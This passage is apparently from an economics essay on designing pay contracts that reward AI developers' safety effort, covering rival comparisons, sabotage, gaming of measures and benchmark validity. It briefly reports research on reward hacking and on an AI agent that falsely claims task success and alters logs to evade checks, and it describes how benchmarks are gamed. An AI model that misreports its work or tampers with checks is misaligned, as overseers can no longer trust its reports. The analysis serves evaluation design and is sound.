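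Like the coin toss in the previous section, the second measure in the last row is unaffected by effort but shows how lucky the team was. Here it is more valuable than an independent measure that responds fully to effort. If the payer subtracts 0.8 times the second measure from the first, the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.36 and no information about effort is lost. Because luck then affects the team's pay less, the payer can put more weight on the first measure.

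A payer could get a second measure by having a red team attack both the model under development and an old model that nobody works on any more. The result on the old model would depend on the testers' skill and on which attacks had become known, neither of which the developers of the new model could affect. If the old model resisted unusually well that year, the attacks were probably weak, and the developers should get less credit for a good result on the new one.

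Negative weights are riskier when the paid party can influence the measure. In the sixth row, the second measure might be an easy test marked by the same lenient grading program as a harder one. A high score on the easy test is evidence that the grading was lenient, so the best contract deducts 0.26 for each point. But in the model, the team can change its scores only through safety effort. A real team could deliberately do badly on the easy test and earn 0.26 for each point it lost. Unless the payer can rule that out, it would do better to ignore the easy test, which would lower effort only from 0.385 to 0.33.

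### Comparing a developer with its rivals

A new way of attacking AI models may work against every developer's systems in the same month. A rival's results are therefore another possible measure of luck, and they should usually get a negative weight in the pay formula. Economists call basing pay on a comparison with others "relative performance evaluation."

In the linear model, the benefit grows with the square of the correlation. Adding a rival's measure raises the developer's effort from 0.33 to 0.58 if the noise in the two measures has a correlation of 0.8, but only to 0.355 if the correlation is 0.3. More rivals help because their average gives a better estimate of the common shock. With four rivals and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, effort rises to 0.67.

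It is uncertain how much of the noise AI developers share. Britain's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*). If the measure were whether testers could find one, every developer would fail, so it couldn't be used to compare them. The time experts needed to find one is more useful. For misuse of biology, it was 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. Shared luck probably can't explain a gap that large, though the report does not establish how much of it came from extra effort by developers.

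*Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) models pay based on pass-or-fail results. In the model, the payer does best to reward a developer for doing better than its rival if the noise in their results is positively correlated, and to reward joint success if the correlation is negative. If the noise is unrelated and neither developer's effort affects the other's results, the payer can treat them separately.

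The red-team example from the previous section illustrates the first case. Careful work, which cost 30, raised the chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.8, and a bonus for passing cost the payer 80 on average. Now suppose that two developers face similar attacks, so that when both are careful, both pass with probability 0.69 instead of the 0.64 expected if their results were unrelated. Each developer then has a 0.11 chance of passing alone, meaning that it passes and the other fails. If only one developer is careless, its chance of passing alone is 0.05. A payer that rewards only passing alone must offer a bonus of 500 to make careful work worthwhile, but its expected payment to each developer falls from 80 to 55.

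Few people would accept a contract that usually pays nothing and occasionally pays 500. If developers dislike risk, Fleckinger and colleagues find that the best contract still compares them, but varies their pay less. A developer earns most for passing alone, somewhat less if both pass, less again if both fail, and least for failing alone.

A simple contest would be easier to run. The payer would give one prize to the developer with the better result and toss a coin to break a tie. Shared shocks would not affect anyone's chance of winning, and the payer would know the total cost in advance. But many careful developers would tie and lose the toss. In this example the prize must be 200, so each developer's expected pay is 100, more than under separate bonuses for passing. The contest becomes cheaper only if the payer would mistake two failures for two passes more than about 69% of the time.

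Some incident counts could plausibly be negatively correlated across companies. If attackers have limited time and concentrate on one company, its rivals may have few incidents that year through no merit of their own. The rivals' low counts would then be a reason to judge the attacked company's record less severely, so its pay should be higher when its rivals have fewer incidents.

Safety work can also help other developers directly. If one company's published research makes its rival more likely to pass, the rival's success is evidence that the first company did the work. Without shared noise, the best contract in the model then rewards both companies when both succeed. An insurer that covers several developers could do this by lowering all their premiums after a good year. Paying developers to beat each other would discourage them from publishing such research.

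### Sabotage and silence

Edward Lazear defined sabotage as costly actions by one worker that harm another's output. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015) review the evidence in *Sabotage in Contests* and find few studies from ordinary workplaces, because hardly anyone records such behaviour. One is a survey of Australian employees, who helped each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. When managers at Microsoft ranked staff against each other, engineers reportedly withheld information to keep colleagues from getting ahead.

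Withholding information is probably the main danger in AI safety. A developer that finds an attack affecting every company's models can fix its own models and then either warn the others or say nothing. If its pay depends on doing better than the others, it gains from staying silent, while its rivals' customers remain exposed. It could also publish attacks on a rival's model before the rival has time to respond.

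Larger rewards make the problem worse. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011), a wider gap between the winner's and loser's pay increased both effort and sabotage. Participants did less damage when the experimenters called it "sabotage", so clear rules against hiding attacks might help a little, even if the payer cannot detect every breach. Chowdhury and Gürtler find that saboteurs mostly target the most able competitor, which in a contest over safety would often be the developer with the safest model.

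### Collusion

Rivals may instead agree to work less. In the example with a bonus of 500, two careful developers each expect 25 after the cost of their work. If both are careless, each has a 0.2 probability of being the only one to pass, so each expects 100. The payer then spends 200 on average and gets no safety work.

Either developer could raise its expected gain from 100 to 145 by secretly resuming careful work, so the agreement is unstable if they deal with each other only once. Fleckinger and colleagues explain that such an agreement is easier to maintain when the parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see each other's effort or can share the proceeds. The leading AI developers are few and watch each other closely, but they compete fiercely for customers, so a formal agreement to neglect safety seems unlikely.

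People can hold back effort without formally agreeing to do so. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, compared the same kind of work under relative pay, where one person's effort lowered the pay of others, and under piece rates, where it did not. The average worker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates, because workers on relative pay partly took the harm to their colleagues into account. This is most likely to matter if a company compares its own safety teams, whose members know each other. Employees of rival companies may care less about each other's bonuses.

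### Rivals who are not alike

Comparison works best between similar competitors. A developer with little chance of beating its rival, even with its best effort, gains little from trying harder. Fleckinger and colleagues cite evidence from golf, where less skilled players did worse in tournaments that included stronger players. Fleckinger and colleagues suggest larger bonuses for weaker competitors when the payer can observe ability.

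A general ranking of AI models would be a poor way to choose similar rivals. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards, and that safeguards work much better against some kinds of harmful request than others. A model with access to a company's network also faces different attacks from one that only answers questions. If the payer puts both in the same comparison group, much of the difference between their results will reflect how customers use the models.

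Developers also have some control over how badly a common shock affects them. Holmström warns against removing all the effects of oil prices from the pay of oil executives, because those prices should influence their investments. An AI developer could prepare for unknown attacks by limiting what its models can access. If its pay excludes every loss that its rivals also suffer, it has less reason to take that precaution. A whole industry could then neglect the same danger without anyone's pay falling.

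Company boards often avoid such comparisons when they set chief executives' pay. Chaigneau and colleagues cite research showing that this pay depends on absolute performance, and a study that found boards did not compare chief executives with rivals when deciding whether to dismiss them. They point out that comparison has drawbacks, including the work of choosing a comparison group, so boards may have good reasons to avoid it. But other research they cite found that executives benefit most from luck at poorly governed companies, which suggests that some boards are just being generous.

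### Indexes that count one signal several times

Boards and rating organisations often weight all the measures in an index equally. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they are correct only if the measures are equally informative after adjusting for the noise they share. Public tests of AI models often overlap, so an index can easily include the same signal several times.

Suppose an index contains four tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests and one record of how quickly the team fixes flaws. Each measure has a sensitivity and a noise variance of 1. The four tests have noise correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the fifth measure's noise is uncorrelated with theirs. The linear model would put about 52% of the weight on the four tests together and 48% on the fifth measure, whereas an equally weighted index puts 80% on the four tests.

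With b = 1 and r = 2 as before, the best weights produce effort of 0.51. The equally weighted index produces 0.44, even if the payer sets the best possible reward per point. A contract based on just one test and the repair record would produce 0.50. The three extra tests lower effort because nobody reduced the weight on the first test when adding them. If a shared flaw lowers all four test scores by a point, the index falls by 0.8 points, although that is essentially one piece of bad luck.

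To recalculate the weights exactly, the payer would need S, which for five measures contains 15 separate numbers, far too many to estimate from a few annual results. It works almost as well here to average the four overlapping tests first, then give that average and the repair record equal weight. Effort is again 0.51, and the payer needs to know only which measures overlap.

A board can weaken a developer's incentive by averaging in a measure that should have a negative weight. Suppose it averages the developer's score with an industry-wide score that the developer cannot affect, and the noise in the two scores has a correlation of 0.8. The best contract based on that average produces effort of only 0.12, compared with 0.33 using the developer's score alone and 0.58 when the industry score is correctly subtracted.

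Adding measures, even well-chosen ones, can weaken incentives if the payer keeps the old target. Suppose a team earns a bonus only if its score exceeds 3, and careful work raises its expected score from 0 to 1. With one measure whose noise has a standard deviation of 2, careful work raises the chance of the bonus from about 7% to 16%. Averaging four such measures with independent noise halves the standard deviation, and careful work then raises the chance only from about 0.1% to 2.3%. Even a careful team needs luck to exceed 3, and averaging makes that much luck less likely.

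Chaigneau and colleagues show that when pay rises gradually above a threshold, less noise also weakens incentives if the threshold is high, but strengthens them if it is low. In the example, the payer could restore the incentive by lowering the target to 0.5, so that careful work raises the chance of the bonus from 31% to 69%. The payer would then pay the bonus much more often, so it should reduce the amount.

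## Do more measures prevent gaming or invite it?

The examples so far assume that a team does only one kind of safety work, but real safety work consists of many tasks. Engineers can train a model to refuse a known list of dangerous requests, which raises a score within days. They can also look for dangers that nobody has listed yet, which may produce nothing a payer can count. A bonus for the score would draw engineers away from looking for unlisted dangers.

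### When the best bonus is no bonus

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) is economists' standard account of this problem. Its main example is a dispute over paying teachers bonuses for pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing and teach only what the test covered. The theory shows that the opponents could be right, and that a fixed salary can be better than a bonus even if the test perfectly measures the subject it covers.

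Suppose a unit of effort on the measured task is worth b₁ to the payer and a unit on the unmeasured task is worth b₂. Effort here means work beyond what the team would do on a plain salary. If the tasks compete for the same people and hours, each unit that a bonus adds to the measured task removes c units from the other. With a noiseless measure and the usual quadratic costs, the best weight is

w = b₁ − cb₂

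If both tasks are worth 1 and c is 0.5, the payer should offer 0.5 per unit of measured work, half of what it is worth. If the unmeasured task is worth 2, the weight should be zero. Noise lowers any positive weight further. But tasks can help each other, which makes c negative. For example, engineers who build a good tool for running known attacks may find it easier to look for new ones. The payer should then reward the measured task more than its own value would justify.

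Holmström and Milgrom also describe a more extreme case, in which a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder takes care. A careless job is worthless, and the builder can move hours freely between speed and care. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to spend all the hours on speed, so the best contract pays a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. A safety review with a deadline bonus could fail in the same way if its value depends on reviewers being curious about what might go wrong.

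Fixed pay works in this model because people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the payer asks. That may be true of many safety researchers, but not of someone with a large shareholding, who already has a strong incentive to raise the share price. Holmström and Milgrom point out that a payer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. For AI developers, the second method would mean giving staff less stock or limiting what they can do to raise its value, such as by requiring approval before each release. A modest safety bonus would do little to offset stock awards as large as those of Anthropic's chief executive.

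Holmström and Milgrom cite evidence from sales and fast food, not safety, but it fits the theory. Electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, instead of independent representatives, when they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

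Payers can also change who does which tasks. Holmström and Milgrom find that payers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with stronger incentives in the first. An AI company could pay one team a bonus for fixing reported flaws and pay another team a flat salary to look for unknown ones.

Nobody can split a chief executive's job this way, because much of it is dividing money and staff between safety and everything else. For such decisions, Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, recommend appointing someone who cares more about the poorly measured goal than the payer does. The payer can then offer strong incentives for the well-measured goal and rely on the manager's own preferences to protect the poorly measured one. Increasing pay for the poorly measured goal would lead to more gaming. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The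 Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, make the same argument about profit and social impact.

Anthropic appears not to tie its executives' pay to safety. On this view, that could be sensible if the executives care more about safety than its investors do. But a board would have to know which candidates really care, and anyone applying for a job worth millions of dollars has a reason to claim they do.

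### Choosing what else to measure

Measuring more of the work could reduce neglect, but *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that measurement is unlikely to keep up as AI systems use more tools. The paper applies Holmström and Milgrom's theory to an AI system whose training reward takes the place of pay. The aspects of quality that can go wrong include one for each tool and one for each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, ten tools produce 55 aspects and twenty produce 210. The argument may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that each aspect needs its own share of the testing budget, whereas one red-team exercise can try many combinations. Even so, payers will have to choose which tasks to measure.

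Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes each measure by two properties. Risk comes from noise. Distortion is the gap between what the measure rewards and what the payer values. To calculate the cost of distortion, suppose that the tasks do not compete and that effort on each costs half its square. The list v contains the value of each task to the payer, and y contains the measure's sensitivity to each. With a weight of s, the team puts effort syᵢ into task i. The payer's gain, after covering the cost of the effort, is

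s(v'y) − s²(y'y)/2

The best weight is v'y divided by y'y, which gives a gain of (v'y)²/(2y'y). If the payer could reward every task at its true value, the gain would be v'v/2. The measure therefore achieves this share of the attainable gain:

(v'y)² / ((v'v)(y'y))

This is the squared cosine of the angle between v and y when they are drawn as arrows on a graph with one axis for each task. Baker proposed the cosine, and Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, squared it so that it equals the share of the gain. The calculation builds on a model by Feltham and Xie (1994) that allows for many tasks and measures.

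Suppose two safety tasks matter equally, so v is (1, 1), and the payer measures only the first, so y is (1, 0). The arrows are 45 degrees apart, so the payer gets at most half of the attainable gain, no matter how large the bonus is.

Now the payer adds a second measure with sensitivities of 1 and 0.2, perhaps another refusal test that includes a few unfamiliar kinds of request. With equal weights, the combined sensitivities are (2, 0.2), and the share rises only to 60%. The payer could in theory reach 100% with a weight of −4 on the first measure and 5 on the second, which would make the combined sensitivities (1, 1). But if each measure has independent noise with a variance of 1, the combined noise has a variance of 41. The team would also lose money whenever it improved its result on the first test alone.

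The next table shows the share of the attainable gain under the best weights, depending on how much the team dislikes risk.

| Risk aversion | First measure only | With a second measure of (1, 0.2) | With a second measure of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 42% | 58% | 83% |
| 2 | 17% | 31% | 33% |

When risk is very costly, a second measure helps mainly by averaging out noise, so it matters little which task it covers. When risk costs little, the payer gains much more if the second measure covers the neglected task. More precise measures would help the payer just as much as a team that minds risk less. The weights of −4 and 5 are best only in the first row. In the last row, they achieve about 2%, even if the payer scales them down by the best amount.

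Budde shows that the angle can mislead if work on one task makes the other harder or easier. The relevant comparison is between the effort that results and the effort the payer wants. In the example with one measured task, the share falls from 50% to 25% if c is 0.5, because the bonus also pulls people off the unmeasured task. It rises to 75% if c is −0.5. A payer therefore needs to know how its engineers' tasks interact, and can't learn this from a list of measures.

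### Why gaming acts like shared noise

Neglect still produces some real safety work. Gaming improves a measure without making the system safer. A developer might, for example, train a model on questions so similar to the test's that it learns to refuse those and little else. The linear model from the previous section can include this by adding hidden manipulation, g:

xᵢ = mᵢe + hᵢg + εᵢ

Each unit of g raises measure i by hᵢ. Manipulation costs the team kg²/2, so k is high when a trick is difficult or dangerous to carry out. The payer gets no benefit from g. Given the weights w, the team chooses

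e = m'w and g = h'w/k

A payer who understands this expects the inflated results and can reduce the fixed sum to match, so it does not overpay on average. But it has to compensate the team for the cost of manipulating, which is (h'w)²/(2k), just as it has to compensate the team for risk, which costs rw'Sw/2. Adding the two costs gives

(r/2) w'(S + hh'/(rk))w

Here hh' is a matrix whose entry for measures i and j is hᵢhⱼ. Gaming therefore has the same effect on the best contract as extra noise that moves every measure open to the trick at once. The earlier formulas still hold after replacing S, so the information in the measures becomes

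I = m'(S + hh'/(rk))⁻¹m

and effort is still b/(1 + r/I). Holmström and Milgrom had noted in a footnote that a suitable cost of manipulation leads to exactly the same incentives as random error in a measure.

The next table uses b = 1, r = 2 and k = 0.5, so rk = 1. Each measure has a sensitivity to effort of 1 and independent noise with variance 1. A unit of manipulation adds 1 to each measure open to it.

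| Measures in the contract | I | Effort | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that the team can game | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Two open to the same trick | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ten open to the same trick | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Any number open to the same trick | below 1 | below 0.33 | below 0.67 |
| One that nobody can game | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0 |
| One of each kind | 1.50 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Ten, each open to a different trick | 5.00 | 0.71 | 0.14 per trick |

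With n measures open to the same trick, I equals n/(1 + n). Averaging them removes most of the independent noise, but the trick raises all of them together, so averaging does not remove its effect. The payer gets less from ten such measures than from a single one that nobody can game.

Adding more measures that are vulnerable to the trick also increases manipulation. The team always manipulates twice as much as it works, because every dollar of weight rewards effort and the trick equally. Extra measures reduce the noise, which makes it worthwhile for the payer to raise the total weight, so effort and manipulation both increase. If the payer instead adds a measure that is immune to the trick, it can move weight away from the vulnerable one. Effort then more than doubles, from 0.20 to 0.43, and manipulation falls.

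Adding measures can invite gaming more directly if a trick takes a lot of work to set up but little to reuse. With the weights in the table, manipulation earns the team a net 0.04 when the contract contains one vulnerable measure and about 0.10 when it contains ten. If preparing the trick costs 0.05, the team will use it only in the second case. A public collection of similar refusal tests could have this effect, since a shortcut that works on one will probably work on the others.

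The payer can also make the trick harder to carry out, for example by requiring the developer to keep records of its training data, which the team would then have to falsify too. With a single measure, doubling k raises effort to 0.25, as much as adding a second vulnerable measure would, but it lowers manipulation to 0.25, whereas the second measure would raise it to 0.50.

A measure that responds to manipulation but not to effort can work as a trap. Suppose a test includes questions whose official answers are wrong. A model that gives those wrong answers has probably seen the answer sheet, so the payer should deduct money for each wrong answer that matches. If manipulation raises the trap measure as much as the ordinary one, effort again rises to 0.25 and manipulation falls to 0.25. The trap stops working once the developer can identify the trap questions.

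*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) studies a related problem in which the paid party is an AI agent that may falsely claim to have finished a task. In Su's model, the agent always claims success when success carries a bonus and nobody checks. Several independent checks sharply reduce how much gaming can go unnoticed. If each of three checks misses a false claim 30% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. But the chance stays at 30% if all three rely on the same log and the agent can alter it. In Su's simulation, a wider set of incentives, including audits, reduced the gaming rate from 33% to 11.5%, though Su has not tested the system in a live product.

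The linear model probably understates the harm from gaming in AI safety. In that model, the payer expects the inflated score and corrects for it, so the only harm counted is the team's wasted work. A customer or regulator who sees the same score may not correct for it, and may allow a dangerous AI system into a hospital as a result.

### Gambling and extreme results

People often summarise these problems as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms behind the law. Three of them add little here. "Regressional" Goodhart occurs because the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, "causal" Goodhart occurs when someone improves something that accompanies safety but doesn't produce it, and "adversarial"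 Goodhart is deliberate gaming.

The fourth, "extremal" Goodhart, is a danger that the linear model omits. A measure that works over the range of results seen so far can fail beyond it. An AI model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests is probably safer than one that refuses 80%. But a developer under pressure to reach 100% might make the model refuse anything that mentions chemicals or computer security, and users might then switch to a less careful product.

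*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error and studies how the kind of error affects the outcome. It finds only a weak form of the law if the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). If very large errors are common enough, and more common than equally large differences in the goal, then among the highest scores, a better score goes with a worse outcome. A payer who gives the largest bonuses for the highest safety scores could then be rewarding the worst developers. The linear model would miss this problem because it uses only variance.

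One protection is to stop increasing pay once a score reaches the range where the payer no longer trusts it. Such a cap is less risky than a bonus that starts at a high threshold, because a threshold encourages teams to gamble. In the earlier example of a bonus for scoring above 3, a careful team had about a 16% chance of earning it. A careless team that did no safety work could raise its chance to about 23% by doubling the standard deviation of the noise, perhaps by basing the score on fewer test runs.

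*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies people who can freely add this sort of noise to their results. To prevent it, the payer must choose a contract under which an unusually good result benefits these people no more than an equally bad one hurts them. If they do not mind risk and their pay has a floor, the best contract pays the same amount for every extra point. This weakens the case for the "live-or-die" contracts described earlier, which suit a pass-or-fail result that the team cannot make more random.

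### Keeping the measures secret

A developer can't easily prepare for a test without knowing what it will be. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service examinations in 1830, saying that candidates who could not predict the questions would have to learn the whole subject. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when this argument holds for pay. It gives the example of the magazine *U.S. News*, which published the exact weights in its ranking of law schools. Some schools raised their students' median test scores by admitting fewer full-time students, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

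In one model, a worker does two tasks and knows which is easier, but the payer does not. The payer wants reasonable effort on both. If the worker knows how much each task counts toward pay, at least one type of worker will neglect a task, even if the payer offers a choice of contracts. The payer therefore writes two pay formulas, each giving more weight to a different task, and commits in advance to choosing between them by coin toss once the work is done.

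Suppose a team has ten days to divide between protections against cyberattacks and protections against biological misuse. Afterward, a coin flip selects one of the two areas, and the team earns $2,000 for each day it spent on that area. Spending all ten days on one area earns $20,000 or nothing, while spending five on each earns $10,000 for certain. The average is the same, so a team that dislikes risk will divide its time unless it finds one area much easier.

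Secrecy exposes the team to more risk whenever it does not split its time evenly, and the payer has to compensate it for that risk. Ederer and colleagues show that some public contract can always produce the same total effort with less risk, so secrecy is worthwhile only if balanced effort is valuable enough. A public contract is better if the payer already knows which task is easier, if the team hardly minds risk, or if the payer does not much need effort on both tasks. Secrecy works best if the team only slightly prefers one task, or if it strongly dislikes risk and the measures have little noise.

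These conditions suggest that secrecy would work better on individual engineers than on a large developer, which has many contracts and may not care about the risk in one of them. They also mean that secrecy can't prevent a trick that works on every test the payer might choose, because the team can prepare it without knowing which test is coming. Choosing at random between ten such tests adds risk but leaves the ratio of manipulation to effort unchanged. Secrecy protects the payer only if the possible tests require different tricks, or if the trick requires knowing the exact questions.

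A payer who can choose the formula after seeing the results might choose whichever pays least. Ederer and colleagues find that such discretion also encourages balanced effort, but staff who expect unfair treatment may refuse the job or ask for a higher salary. The payer could avoid this problem by having an outsider toss the coin, or by giving the formula to an outsider before the work begins.

The payer should probably publish the subjects of the tests and keep the questions secret, as most examiners do. Developers should know that resistance to cyberattacks counts, because otherwise the bonus gives them no particular reason to work on it. They don't need to know which attacks the testers will use. The payer must replace the questions regularly, since a developer may be able to see them when the testers send them to its servers, and staff who move between companies will remember them. New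 questions make it harder to compare results from year to year, so the payer should repeat some old ones, preferably ones it has never published.

### Four tests for a measure

For a single measure with noise variance σ², the formula for information becomes

I = m² / (σ² + h²/(rk))

Suppose a developer's own test has a sensitivity of 2 and a noise variance of 1, but each unit of manipulation raises the score by 2. If rk is 0.5, the test's I is 0.44. An ungameable outside measure with half the sensitivity and twice the noise variance has an I of 0.5. A payer who looked only at how precisely each measure tracks effort would wrongly choose the developer's test.

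The payer should first check whether safety effort changes a proposed measure. They can do this by taking the measure before and after work that experts agree made a system safer. A correlation between safety effort and the measure across companies is weaker evidence, because it may reflect differences in their customers. The payer should also identify which safety tasks don't affect the measure, since the bonus may draw people away from them.

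The second is how noisy the measure is. Repeating the measurement on an unchanged system gives a rough estimate, but only if the things that normally vary, such as the testers and the attacks they know, also vary between repetitions. Rerunning the same automated test would mostly show whether the software gives consistent results.

The third consideration is how easily someone could game the measure. The payer could hire a few engineers to raise the result as much as possible without making the system safer, and record how long they need. If they succeed in an afternoon, the measure should carry little weight. The engineers should also try their best trick on the other measures in the contract, because a new measure helps much less if the same trick works on the existing ones.

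The last consideration is whether someone else can check the measure. A back-check is a second, independent measurement of something that a developer or auditor has reported. With the single vulnerable measure in the earlier table, the weight was 0.20, so each unit of manipulation earned the team 0.20. If the payer back-checks one result in ten and the team loses 2 for every unit of manipulation discovered, the expected loss per unit is also 0.20, and even a little manipulation no longer pays. The payer could then raise the weight to 0.33, the weight for a measure nobody could game, if it also raised the penalty to about 3.3. An honest team would bear no extra risk unless the checker made mistakes. The checker has to measure the system itself, because recalculating the score from the developer's own logs would only confirm a manipulated result.

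## Do evaluation scores and red-team results reflect safety effort?

An evaluation score is the easiest safety measure to put into a contract. A developer can run a fixed set of questions overnight before a release and report a single number. A red-team exercise costs more and gives a messier result, but human attackers can change their approach as they learn. For either measure, a payer needs to know how much safety effort changes it, how much it varies by chance, how easily someone could game it and whether others can check it.

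### Scores that rise with scale

Many safety scores go up when a developer simply trains a larger model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, correlate with general capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of ordinary ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They then calculated one capability score per model, using the weighted sum of results that varied most between models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in results across the twelve benchmarks.

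They then scored every safety benchmark so that higher meant safer, ranked the models by capability and by each benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
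| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists attempts to get past its safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

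For comparison, the ordinary ability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, so the benchmarks in the first four rows correlate with capability at least as strongly as ability tests do with each other on average. Ren and colleagues put around half of the safety benchmarks they studied in this group, and found similar correlations with the computing power used in training.

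A bonus for a higher TruthfulQA score would mostly reward a team for making the model larger. The larger model may repeat fewer falsehoods, which is useful, but the company was going to train it anyway. The score is much weaker evidence of safety work once the payer knows how capable the model is. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations have probably changed.

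The choice of scoring formula can greatly affect how closely a safety score tracks a model's accuracy. Researchers call a model calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. Ren and colleagues compared two standard formulas for measuring calibration. Scores from one had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while scores from the other had a correlation of 0.20, because the first formula also rewards a model for knowing more answers.

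A payer could correct for capability by subtracting the score expected of any equally capable model. Suppose a safety score rises by 2 points for each month of safety work and by 3 points for each step up in capability. If a new model is two steps more capable and scores 8 points higher, capability accounts for 6 of those points, so the payer should credit the team with only 2. The developer could cheat by making its model do badly on the capability tests, although it usually wants high scores there to attract customers.

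The correction also requires a good estimate of the relationship, which takes more than a few models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared one safety measure with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.85 across their first nine models and 0.16 across twenty.

It would be simpler to test the same model before and after the safety work, which holds most of its capability constant. There is evidence that some scores respond to such work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability by much more than greater capability alone would predict. But a team paid for improvement benefits if the starting version scores badly, so someone else should choose that version.

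The negative correlations in the table cause the opposite problem. More capable models did somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, so a developer whose score stays level from one generation to the next may have worked hard on safety. On WMDP, a developer could raise its score by releasing a weaker model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may judge GPT-5 worse than GPT-2 because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon. The remaining danger should influence whether a company releases a model, but a bonus for safety effort should depend on how much the team reduced the danger.

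### Tests that share a name

Two boards that both pay for "low bias" or "agent safety" could reward quite different developers if they choose different benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks meant to test the same safety property often ranked the models differently. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject. Format can therefore add shared noise to the scores, since a model that handles multiple-choice questions well will gain on every test that uses them.

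One widely reported test of bias, BBQ accuracy, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Desai and colleagues point out that it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. Ren and colleagues had found that BBQ's correlation with capability was 0.77 for questions that contained enough information to answer them and −0.37 for ambiguous questions. A board that tied pay to scores on the first kind of question would probably be rewarding reasoning ability.

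The choice of test can reverse the safety ranking of AI agents. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did, InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 but was the worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, correctly identifying only 4% of them. AgentHarm's main score gives credit for any part of a harmful task left undone, so a model that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses.

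The three benchmarks test different behaviour, so none of this makes them invalid. But a payer has to decide which behaviour it wants before choosing a test, and should not rely on apparent trade-offs between tests in a few models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between safety on AgentHarm and clearing harmless records on R-Judge with seven models, but only 0.02 with 18.

### Practising on the test and picking the best result

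The clearest evidence of what developers do when a score matters comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It measures popularity, not safety, but developers could use the same tactics on a safety score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons. Most of its lead authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

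Developers receive many of the questions that Arena users ask, and can train on them. In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test made of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the change had limited benefit on other tasks. A safety team could raise its score in the same way, by training on material that resembles the payer's test.

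The site also let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. By a rough calculation, the best of 27 identical copies with that margin of error would score about 20 points above its true level on average.

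In the earlier linear example, a bonus on a single measure produced effort worth only 0.33 points. Submitting ten identical copies and keeping the best score would add about 1.5 points without any safety work.

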